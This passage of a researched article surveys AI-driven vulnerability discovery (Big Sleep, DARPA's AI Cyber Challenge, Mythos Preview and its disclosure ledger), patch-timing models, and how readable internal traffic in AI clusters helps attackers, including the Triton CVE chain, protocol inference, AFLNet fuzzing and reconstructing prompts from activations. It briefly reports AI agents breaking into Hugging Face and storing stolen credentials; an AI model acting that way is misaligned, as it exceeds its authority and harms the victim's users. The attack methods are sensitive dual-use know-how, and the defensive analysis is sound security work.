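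An expert can need hours to refute such a report, while a sanitizer can test the input supplied with it in seconds. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Opus 4.6. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real flaws, because the researchers had discarded everything the sanitizer did not confirm. The check also makes it practical to run a thousand agents at once, since nobody has to read reports from the agents that found nothing.

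A sanitizer detects only memory errors. To find a flaw like the one in vLLM's key check, an agent needs a different test, such as sending a request without a key and seeing whether the server answers. As with fuzzing, someone also has to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the real program.

### From one flaw in SQLite to DARPA's final

In October 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a database library built into many programs. Google's researchers had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes, so it was searching for variants of known flaws. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before it reached an official release. Google described it as the first exploitable memory flaw that an AI agent had found in widely used software. This is a single case, and the account of the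 search comes only from Google.

A larger test followed in August 2025, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

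DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts give 77% and 61%. The 68% is the share of all planted flaws. The announcement describes it as a share of the flaws identified, but that would be 80% (43 of 54).

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the average cost of about $152 per task as the cost per success, not per flaw found. A success could be an input that proves a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning from another tool, or a report linking several of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, excluding the cost of the two years of work on the systems.

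Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, tested in *SoK* how much of this needed language models. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer for up to six hours on the parts of the programs that contained flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models. Java programs often accept only input with a complicated structure, which a model can write after reading the code.

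Much of the ranking depended on reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and another produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

They also gave two simple agents an input that triggered each flaw and had them write patches. One agent correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and the other fixed 33, and the language models cost about $340 in total. Some other patches passed every automatic test but were wrong, so two people had to check the results by hand, which took two person-weeks. The finalists were later offered prize money for flaws in important open-source software and had found 83 real ones by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

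### Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

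Mythos Preview is also much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. When Carlini and colleagues had the models try to exploit Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

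These are the developer's tests of its own product. The best outside support comes from organisations that fixed what the model found, because they had to accept that the flaws were real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month, but that total comes through Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it.

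### Claimed, confirmed and fixed

For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a running count. On 2 November 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

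Anthropic (2026) gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376), but this rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates because the firms mostly review findings that look severe. Findings counted as "valid" also include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the firms' review.

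Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the claims about Glasswing with Anthropic's own ledger almost five months after the project began. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 as fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, saw the many withdrawals as a reason to doubt the true-positive rate. He also cited curl, where one of five reported flaws was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

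Severity ratings depend on who gives them. The security firms agreed exactly with the model's rating in 88% of cases, but Anthropic hired those firms. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both the model and a maintainer, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic explains that many projects have their own severity rules, which the model doesn't have when it rates a flaw. That is plausible, but it also means that the model's ratings are a poor guide to what an operator should fix first.

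In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. The company withholds them so that attackers can't use unfixed flaws, but it publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the details before their release. The number of fixes was low partly because of timing. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had been fixed as of 22 May. By November the share had risen to 12%.

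The backlog of unfixed flaws still grew. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira, which estimated that there were about 25 verified flaws and 1.5 fixes a day in the spring. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and counted 532 more fixes, or about 21 and 3 a day. Some maintainers fix flaws quietly, so the true number of fixes is probably higher.

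### CyberGym, ExploitGym and newer models

Benchmarks allow a more even comparison between models, though they test narrower skills. In CyberGym, an agent gets a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. GPT-5 solved 22% of the tasks in 2025, and Anthropic reports 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that collects such scores, warns against comparing the two because the first comes from a sample of 300 tasks and the second from all 1,507. In Anthropic's own results, scores rose from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 67% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The flaws are public, so a model may have learned some of them from its training data.

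ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. With the developers' safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview did this for 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that both models had scored near the maximum on older tests, which hid the difference between them. On newer tests, where higher scores were still possible, Mythos Preview was far ahead. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws, because it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

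OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the security company Penligent. ExploitBench is a newer test that also uses flaws known in advance. During OpenAI's evaluations, Astra reportedly found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports results from its FrontierCyber tests, which use current software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared route to success. Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any task in the highest category, "Elite". A model can therefore get a perfect benchmark score and still fail on the hardest real targets.

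### Flaws beneath the inference server

The CVE records that Anthropic had made public by 2 November cover flaws in a lot of the software that inference servers and training frameworks depend on, but none in the servers or frameworks themselves. The affected software includes the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the web server nginx, and the image libraries ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR. It also includes runc, which starts containers on many Kubernetes clusters and had a flaw that let a malicious container image write to the host machine's files.

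Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates customers sharing a physical machine. This finding may matter more to an operator of rented GPUs, since a customer could use the error to write into the host program's memory. The developers had used a memory-safe language, which normally prevents such errors, but a virtual machine monitor has to handle raw memory in a few places, and the flaw was in one of them. The model failed to build a working exploit.

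Inference servers aren't on the list, but they may still have flaws. Anthropic names a project only when the disclosure period for a finding ends, and most of the 5,087 findings are still secret. People found the flaws in vLLM's key check and in ShadowMQ by reading source code and searching for a known mistake, and an agent can do both.

### What maintainers have to do

At first, language models brought maintainers a flood of worthless reports. At the end of January 2026, Stenberg stopped paying for reports about curl because too many of them described invented flaws. The reports then improved, and by October he was describing large numbers of good ones, though many were correct about a bug but wrong about whether it affected security, and few included a fix.

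OpenSSL has had a similar year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* gives the project's own figures. OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70 a month. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. Even at four hours each, 400 reports would take 1,600 hours, which is most of one engineer's working year. About nine-tenths of that time would go to reports that lead to no CVE.

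Different people also run the same tools and find the same flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. False reports also persist. Google suspended its rewards for flaws in open-source software from 1 October because of a sharp rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Rewards probably attract people who send in whatever a model produces, which would explain why Google's experience in the autumn differed from that of curl, which no longer pays for reports.

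Having models write the fixes would be of limited help. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the vulnerability, so most of the effort goes into judging the report. Patches also need review, as the wrong ones after DARPA's final showed. Anthropic puts the average time to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers have asked it to send fewer reports.

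Companies that search their own code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws reported to them. A company's own engineers can review a finding, change the code and ship it without reporting the flaw to a stranger or agreeing on a publication date. Several coalitions now try to give open-source projects similar help, and in July the US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle to collect reports and distribute patches.

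### The race after disclosure

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites a report by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready also protects users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build an exploit from public clues about a flaw. Open-source projects work in public, so a small change to a parser can be enough of a clue even if nobody mentions security. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects have to release fixes faster.

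Defenders have more steps to complete. After the maintainers publish a fix, databases have to list it, scanners have to update, and operators have to test the new version before they install it. Tuskira estimates that a typical large company installs a fix three to five months after the flaw is privately reported. Testing alone takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages, because a fix that checks input more strictly can reject data that used to work.

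The time attackers need was already falling before these models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated the average time from a fix to the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. In the TechRadar article, Jamie Thomas of IBM says it can now be as short as 29 minutes and is often negative. A negative time means that attackers used the flaw before a fix existed, so faster patching could not have prevented those attacks. The 29 minutes is an extreme case and a poor guide to how long a typical operator has.

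### How many machines are still open

A simple model shows what a given patching speed achieves. Suppose that in every period of *h* days, operators patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable. The share still open after *t* days is then

$$U(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

In 2024, Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack. With a half-life of 55 days, 94% of machines are still vulnerable on day 5 (2^(−5/55)), compared with 50% if the half-life is five days.

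| Half-life | Open on day 1 | Open on day 5 | Open on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| 5 days | 87% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% | almost none |

Patching eleven times as fast makes a large difference after a month but very little on the first day. If an exploit appears within hours, most machines are still vulnerable under any of these schedules. To have 95% of machines patched by day 5, operators would need to halve the number of unpatched machines about every 28 hours.

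The model underestimates how many machines remain vulnerable, both early and late. If everybody tests a new version for two weeks before installing it, 100% of machines are still vulnerable on day 5, not the 94% the model predicts. Some machines never get the fix because their owners have forgotten them, so the real curve flattens out above zero. The model also assumes that machines are patched independently, but a single operator tends to patch a whole group of servers in one evening.

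Installing every patch immediately has its own dangers. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one day in July. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within about a week. The timing suggests that hurried patches were breaking things, but it doesn't prove that a patch caused any particular outage.

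### Which fixes come first

When an operator can't install every fix at once, the severity score alone is a weak basis for deciding which to install first. Tuskira proposes also asking whether the vulnerable code runs in production, who can reach it, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and whether an existing protection already blocks the attack. Each flaw then gets an emergency fix, a scheduled fix or a written decision to wait. In Tuskira's example, a critical flaw in nginx seems to threaten 1,200 servers, and each question reduces the number that need urgent attention.

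A rough calculation can combine the same considerations. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker can reach the flaw in the coming month, *e* the chance that an attacker who can reach it will use it, and *d* the damage in dollars. The expected loss from waiting a month is

$$L=r\cdot e\cdot d.$$

The values below are invented, for an operator with a public inference server and a cluster behind it.

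| Flaw | Severity score | *r* | *e* | *d* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoder that handles users' files, with attacks under way elsewhere | 7.5 | 1 | 0.5 | $2 million | $1,000,000 |
| Socket inside the cluster that reads pickles | 9.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Email checker that nothing uses | 9.8 | 0.001 | 0.4 | $2 million | $800 |

Sorting by severity would put the decoder last, although it accounts for most of the expected loss. The time each fix takes changes the order again. Suppose testing a new version of the decoder takes 20 hours, while adding a firewall rule that closes the socket takes one. The firewall rule prevents $200,000 of expected loss per hour of work, and the new decoder prevents $50,000. Refusing video uploads also takes an hour and prevents nearly all of the $1 million. The operator should therefore refuse video uploads first,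 then add the firewall rule, and then test the new decoder.

The probabilities are guesses, and *e* is the hardest to estimate. An entry in CISA's list of exploited flaws justifies a high value. The lack of an entry means little in the first days, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody notices an attack. For a flaw that strangers can reach, it now makes sense to assume an exploit will exist within a day of the fix.

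### Who gains more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They cite fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now protects hundreds of open-source projects. Developers can search their code before release, so many flaws would never reach a user. They have the source code even when attackers don't, and under Project Glasswing they had the strongest model first. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have the short-term advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly.

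Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. He adds that guardrails can't keep sophisticated users from misusing models, partly because those users can run open models, which anyone can download and use without restrictions. Attackers also have less work to do, because they need only one flaw that works on one machine, while maintainers have to assess every report and fix each flaw without breaking anything, and every operator then has to install the fix. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can carry out a break-in themselves.

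In the exploit seller's records that Ablon and Bogart examined, outsiders rediscovered a median of 5.7% of the flaws per year. If researchers with the same model keep sending Torvalds the same flaws, rediscovery must now be much more common, at least for flaws these models find easily. Fixing such a flaw then keeps attackers who would also have found it from using it, which strengthens the case for searching and reporting. But attackers are also more likely to already know about each flaw that waits in a queue. Garrity counted 18 published findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

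The outcome therefore depends mostly on how fast a given piece of software gets repaired. A browser maker with its own security staff and automatic updates probably benefits already. An operator of AI systems is worse off, because an inference server depends on hundreds of packages, many of them maintained by volunteers, and restarting a cluster in the middle of a training run is expensive. Attackers probably have the advantage over that operator until repair catches up with discovery. Protections that work without a patch, such as closed ports and isolated decoders, matter more to the operator than they did two years ago.

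Even a quickly written exploit is useless until the attacker finds a machine running the vulnerable version. Attackers scan the public internet for such machines, but inside a cluster, the messages between machines may already reveal which software each one runs.

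## What readable internal messages tell an attacker

The machines in a cluster send one another everything from one-line status reports to complete copies of a model. Anyone who can read this traffic can learn what software the cluster runs and often what its users are asking.

| Message | What it contains | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling commands | Which request runs next, its tokens and its settings | None by default in vLLM |
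| Health metrics | Load, model name, often the Python version | Often plain HTTP |
| Package downloads | Names and versions of packages | Encrypted from PyPI, sometimes plain HTTP from an internal mirror |
| Credentials | Service tokens, cloud keys, database passwords | Depends on the channel that carries them |
| Checkpoints | All the weights | Encrypted to most cloud storage, often not to a shared file system |
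| Gradients | One number for every weight | Usually none |
| Activations | A model's intermediate results for each token | Usually none |
| KV cache | Stored attention data for each token | Usually none |
| Messages between agents | Text, code, findings, sometimes passwords | Depends on the service that stores them |

vLLM describes all communication between the machines of a deployment as "insecure by default". This covers PyTorch's distributed features, the transfer of the cache, and the traffic between workers that share a model.

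Operators leave the large transfers unencrypted mainly for speed. A model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 16 GB if each number takes two bytes. In the common ring method of averaging, each of *N* workers sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times that amount in every training step, or almost 32 GB when *N* is large, and encryption adds work for every byte. Metrics and commands are small, so encrypting them would hardly slow training. Operators leave them readable mainly because they trust the closed network, and because encryption needs a certificate on every machine and somebody to renew it.

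### Who can read which messages

An attacker on the internet sees only the replies to their own requests, including any error messages. A neighbouring tenant normally sees no more, unless the provider has partitioned the network badly.

An attacker who controls one machine in the cluster can read whatever that machine sends and receives. With administrator rights, the attacker can also read the traffic of other containers on the same machine. Network switches deliver most messages only to their destination, so the attacker doesn't automatically see what two other machines send each other. But some messages go to every machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes how the secondary machines in vLLM's older engine subscribe to a channel on the primary one. An attacker on any of them would receive the commands the primary machine broadcasts.

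The attacker can also connect to a service and request data from it. PyTorch's exposed coordination service, for example, holds the information that workers need to find one another.

RDMA traffic bypasses the processor, so ordinary recording programs inside a machine miss it, but an attacker who controls a switch can copy it along with all the other traffic passing through. Malicious code in an installed package doesn't need the network, because it runs inside the program that handles the data and can read it before encryption or after decryption.

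### Names and version numbers

Many services send their name and version when a client connects. One of the recorded sessions that researchers used to build AFLNet, a tool for testing network services, begins with a file server's greeting, which gives its name and version, LightFTP 2.0a. Package downloads reveal more, because the name of a Python package file includes the version, and pip sends its own version, Python's and the operating system's with each request. An attacker who sees a machine fetch vLLM 0.21.0 knows that that version's key check has the flaw that the developers fixed in 0.22.0.

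Error messages can help identify a piece of software even when its version isn't stated. A Python error report often lists file names, functions and line numbers. Line numbers shift as developers edit a file, so an attacker can look up which releases have a given function at a given line.

The attacker can then compare the software's version number with the affected range, which a CVE entry usually gives. But Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old release and keep the old version number, so a machine can look vulnerable when it isn't. The xz package in NVIDIA's container could also mislead an attacker, because its version string starts with the number of a back-doored release. Even when the match is correct, the operator may not have turned on the vulnerable feature.

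A version number helps an attacker even if no CVE exists for that version. If the software is open source, the attacker can install the same release on their own machine and search it for unknown flaws for as long as they like, without sending the victim any messages.

### The error message in Triton

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory that has a long, random name. The security of this setup depended on outsiders not knowing the name. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, reports that a very large request could trigger an error message that showed the user the full name.

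The name did little damage alone, but it opened the way to further flaws. According to Wiz, an attacker without an account could combine them to take over the server, steal models, read users' data and change the answers. Three CVEs cover the case:

- CVE-2025-23320 is the leak itself. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) classifies it as an error message containing sensitive information.
- CVE-2025-23319 is an out-of-bounds write, where the program writes outside the memory reserved for the data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives it a score of 8.1.
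- CVE-2025-23334 is an out-of-bounds read, with a score of 5.9 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025).

NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in version 25.07 and announced the fix on 4 August, 81 days after Wiz's report. An operator who prioritised patches by severity score alone could have left the flaw rated 5.9 for later, although it was part of the same takeover.

Another vulnerability involving shared memory appeared within weeks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), from September, describes an access control flaw that let an attacker corrupt memory by identifying and accessing a shared memory region. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.08 as the version with the fix. Removing a secret from one error message evidently wasn't enough, and a service is safer if knowing an internal name doesn't give an outsider access.

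Two researchers at Sea Security also found what appears to be the same leak. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), which passes researchers' findings to vendors, sent their report to NVIDIA on 3 June, 19 days after Wiz sent its own. One case proves little, but it fits the suspicion that flaws in popular inference servers stay secret for less time than those Ablon and Bogart studied.

### Passwords and agents' messages

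An attacker who finds a password in the traffic may not need a software flaw. For example, anyone who copies Ray's token can submit jobs.

Messages between AI agents are a newer source of information for attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in by AI agents. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own and reported that they had used a previously unknown flaw in a package mirror and had stored credentials and findings in messages to one another. Such messages are mostly ordinary text, so an attacker can read them without having to work out a format. They may also record what an agent tried and why it failed, which an intruder would otherwise have to learn by trial and error.

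### Working out a message format

Other internal messages are just bytes. To send a service something that it will accept, an attacker has to know the format, and recordings can reveal much of it. Suppose somebody who has never seen the code records three messages in the invented note format from the example of fuzzing:

| Total length | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84 | 89 | 2 | 5 |
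| 15 | 84 | 89 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | 84 | 89 | 1 | 3 |

The first two bytes never change, so they probably mark the start of a note. Byte 3 takes few values, so it probably gives the type. Byte 4 is always the total length minus four, so it is the length of the text that follows. Three messages were enough to locate this length field, which the programmer forgot to check.

Researchers call this *protocol inference*. By noting which message follows which, a program can also draw a *state machine*, a map of the situations a service can be in and the messages that lead from one to the next.

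Recorded traffic reveals the formats of only the messages sent during the recording. *MultiFuzz* (2025) mentions two earlier tools, PULSAR and BBuzz, that extract message formats from captured traffic. They are easy to use but have trouble reaching the later stages of a conversation, because the messages they build often break the session.

Language models alone have not solved the problem. *SEMPRE* (2026) reports F1 scores for an off-the-shelf model. An F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the real structure it found, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.69 on Modbus, a simple industrial protocol, and less than 0.50 on three others, including FTP and DNS. The paper's own system also runs the program and tracks how it uses each byte, which requires a copy of the program.

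Other results also favour people who have the code. In *Extracting Protocol Format as State Machine via Controlled Static Loop Analysis* (2023), fuzzers that used formats taken from source code covered 1.2 to 3.3 times as much of the program as fuzzers that used formats from older tools. They also found twelve zero-days, two of which the other fuzzers found. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol* (2024) used a language model to derive the state machine from the code. Using that state machine, a fuzzer covered about 22% more statements than with Netzob or NetPlier, which work from recorded traffic.

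An attacker targeting vLLM or SGLang would do better to read the public source code than to decode recorded traffic. Decoding traffic is a greater danger to the private software that large laboratories write for themselves. Recordings of open-source systems still show which optional features an operator has turned on, information that isn't in the public code.

### AFLNet and recorded conversations

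Recordings can also serve as starting inputs for a fuzzer. Blindly altering network messages works badly. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) cites a study in which programs rejected up to 90% of the messages altered by the fuzzer AFL for invalid syntax. Services also require messages in a certain order. A file server won't create a directory before the user has logged in, so a fuzzer that sends one message at a time never tests the code behind the login.

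Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, presented the first coverage-guided fuzzer built for this situation. It needs no description of the protocol beyond how to split a recording into messages and where to find the status code in a reply. It then works as follows:

1. *Replay.* AFLNet plays the client's side of the recording to the server and reads the code in each reply, such as 230 for a successful login. It treats each code as a state and builds a state machine from them.
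2. *Choose a state.* It prefers states that it has rarely tested and those that led to discoveries before.
3. *Divide the recording.* The messages M₁ lead to the chosen state, M₂ are those that the server handles there, and M₃ are the rest.
4. *Alter the middle.* AFLNet changes only M₂, by altering bytes or by adding, deleting, repeating or swapping whole messages, and sends

$$M'=\langle M_1,\ \text{mutate}(M_2),\ M_3\rangle .$$

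5. *Keep what is new.* If the server runs new code or moves between states in a new way, AFLNet adds M′ to its collection.

Because M₁ stays intact, the server normally reaches the chosen state before the altered message arrives. To test the login, for example, AFLNet sends a valid user name, alters the password message, and then sends the rest of the session in case the effect appears only later.

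Pham and colleagues tested AFLNet on two servers, LightFTP and the video streaming server Live555, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each tool. AFLNet covered 60% more branches on average than BooFuzz, which starts from a hand-written model of the protocol. It also beat a version of AFL that ignores states, but nearly all of this advantage came from LightFTP. The two were about equal on Live555, which has shorter conversations. AFLNet found two unknown flaws in Live555, both with a score of 9.8. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain in *AFLNet Five Years Later* that one of them lay behind a shortcut between two states that isn't in the protocol's specification. A recording of a normal client wouldn't have included this shortcut, but it brought the fuzzer close enough to find it.

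AFLNet supported 17 protocols by November 2024, including HTTP, which an AI system's gateway uses. The list doesn't include ZMQ or RDMA, so someone who wanted to test a cluster's internal messages would have to extend AFLNet.

### Faster and simpler successors

AFLNet is slow because it sends messages through the operating system's network functions, waits between them, and resets the server after every input, according to *APFuzz* (2026). Later tools save a snapshot of the server in the chosen state and return to it, or pass messages through shared memory. The paper on one of these tools, SnapFuzz, reported speeds up to 62.8 times AFLNet's.

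*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) needs no physical network because it tests simulators that run all the devices of a wireless network in one process. It adds a hook where the devices pass packets to each other. The hook first records normal traffic, and InterceptFuzz arranges this traffic as a tree in which each point stands for a sequence of packets. An ordinary fuzzer then chooses a point and an altered packet, and InterceptFuzz replays the recorded packets leading to that point before delivering the altered one. It found seven previously unknown kinds of crash in OpenThread, which commercial smart-home devices use, and the maintainers have fixed them.

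The researchers in the same study also built a very simple fuzzer, Concat, which joins all the messages of a recording into one input, alters any part of it, and splits it again at a marker. Concat covered more branches than AFLNet in every run on OpenThread and on a Wi-Fi simulator. On OpenThread it found the same kinds of crash as InterceptFuzz, though some of them in fewer runs. AFLNet was at a disadvantage because these protocols have no status codes and the researchers had to write a substitute. But the result suggests that a good recording and a fast modern fuzzer can matter more than a clever way of tracking states.

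*AFL-ICP* (2026), which tests industrial protocols with help from their specifications, suggests the same conclusion. It reached 46% more states than AFLNet but covered only about 12% more lines of code. Many of the additional states seem to have used code that the fuzzer had already tested.

Encryption limits how an attacker can use recordings. According to *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol*, AFLNet can test only the part of an encrypted protocol that comes before both sides agree on keys, because it doesn't have those keys. An attacker can get around this by running their own copy of the service with encryption turned off, but they would then have to record their own traffic, which won't show how the victim uses the service.

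### Timing requests to vLLM and SGLang

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to inference servers. Each input is a timed list of individually valid requests. The paper's tool, GRIEF, changes when requests arrive, which of them overlap and when a client cancels. It uses response times and events in the KV cache to decide which lists to keep.

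Testing vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a very small model produced 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVEs. In the kind most serious for confidentiality, one request reused stale KV cache data from another. In one example, the model confidently gave a wrong value copied from the other request, and the server reported no error.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tool has to separate such contamination from harmless variation. GRIEF repeats the requests under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It then compares how likely the model considers the two tokens in the repeat:

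$$\Delta=\log p(\text{new token})-\log p(\text{original token}).$$

If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could explain the change. If they are 0.90 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.1, so the original token probably came from a fault in the server.

Zhao and colleagues generated their requests artificially, and their attacker is an ordinary customer who can't read the network. Recordings of real traffic would probably make the search easier, because they include the timing and the mixture of requests that a particular cluster handles. A defender can make such recordings too, and has better access to them.

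### Prompts from activations

Gradients, activations and cache data come from users' prompts and from training data. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original prompts or training data from these numbers, even though they look meaningless.

An attacker can get the prompt most easily from scheduling commands, which often include it as token numbers. If the model's vocabulary is public, the attacker can look up the text for each number.

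Activations take more effort to read than text. When operators divide a model's layers among several machines, the first machine receives the text, computes its layers and sends the resulting activations on. The later machines usually can't see the text, as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes, but they do see the activations. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits of information. In a large model, the activations for that token may consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits, so they have ample room to encode which token it was.

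With a copy of the model, an attacker can search for the prompt one token at a time. The first token's activations depend only on that token, so the attacker can compute them for all 128,000 candidates and pick the closest match to the intercepted activations. The second token's activations depend on the first two tokens, but the attacker already knows the first, so there are again only 128,000 candidates. A 100-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million comparisons, compared with 128,000¹⁰⁰ if the attacker had to try every possible prompt. The same reasoning applies to the KV cache, which a cluster sends over the network when it splits prefill from decode.

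The search needs the weights of every layer before the point where the attacker is listening. If the operator runs an open model, anyone can download them. If the model is secret, an attacker on a machine that holds only later layers can't get the earlier weights from it. The attacker could instead send many prompts, record the activations each one causes, and train a second model to turn activations back into text. This requires a customer account and a view of the network, and the result is likely to be less exact. Noise or strong rounding in the activations also makes close candidates harder to tell apart.

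Images are harder to reconstruct than text. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026), which studies models that accept both, explains that attacks on text prompts rely on text being made of tokens from a fixed list, and images have no such list. Earlier attacks did rebuild images from activations, but only training images from small classification networks, where an attacker needs little compute to train a model that turns activations back into images. A user's image can show anything, and the models that process it are far larger.

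This research concerns models that people split across many consumer devices, where a stranger may well own the next machine. In a company's own cluster, an attacker would have to break in first. An attacker who takes over the API server can read every prompt directly. Activations matter to an attacker who has reached only a later worker or a network link.

### Training data from gradients

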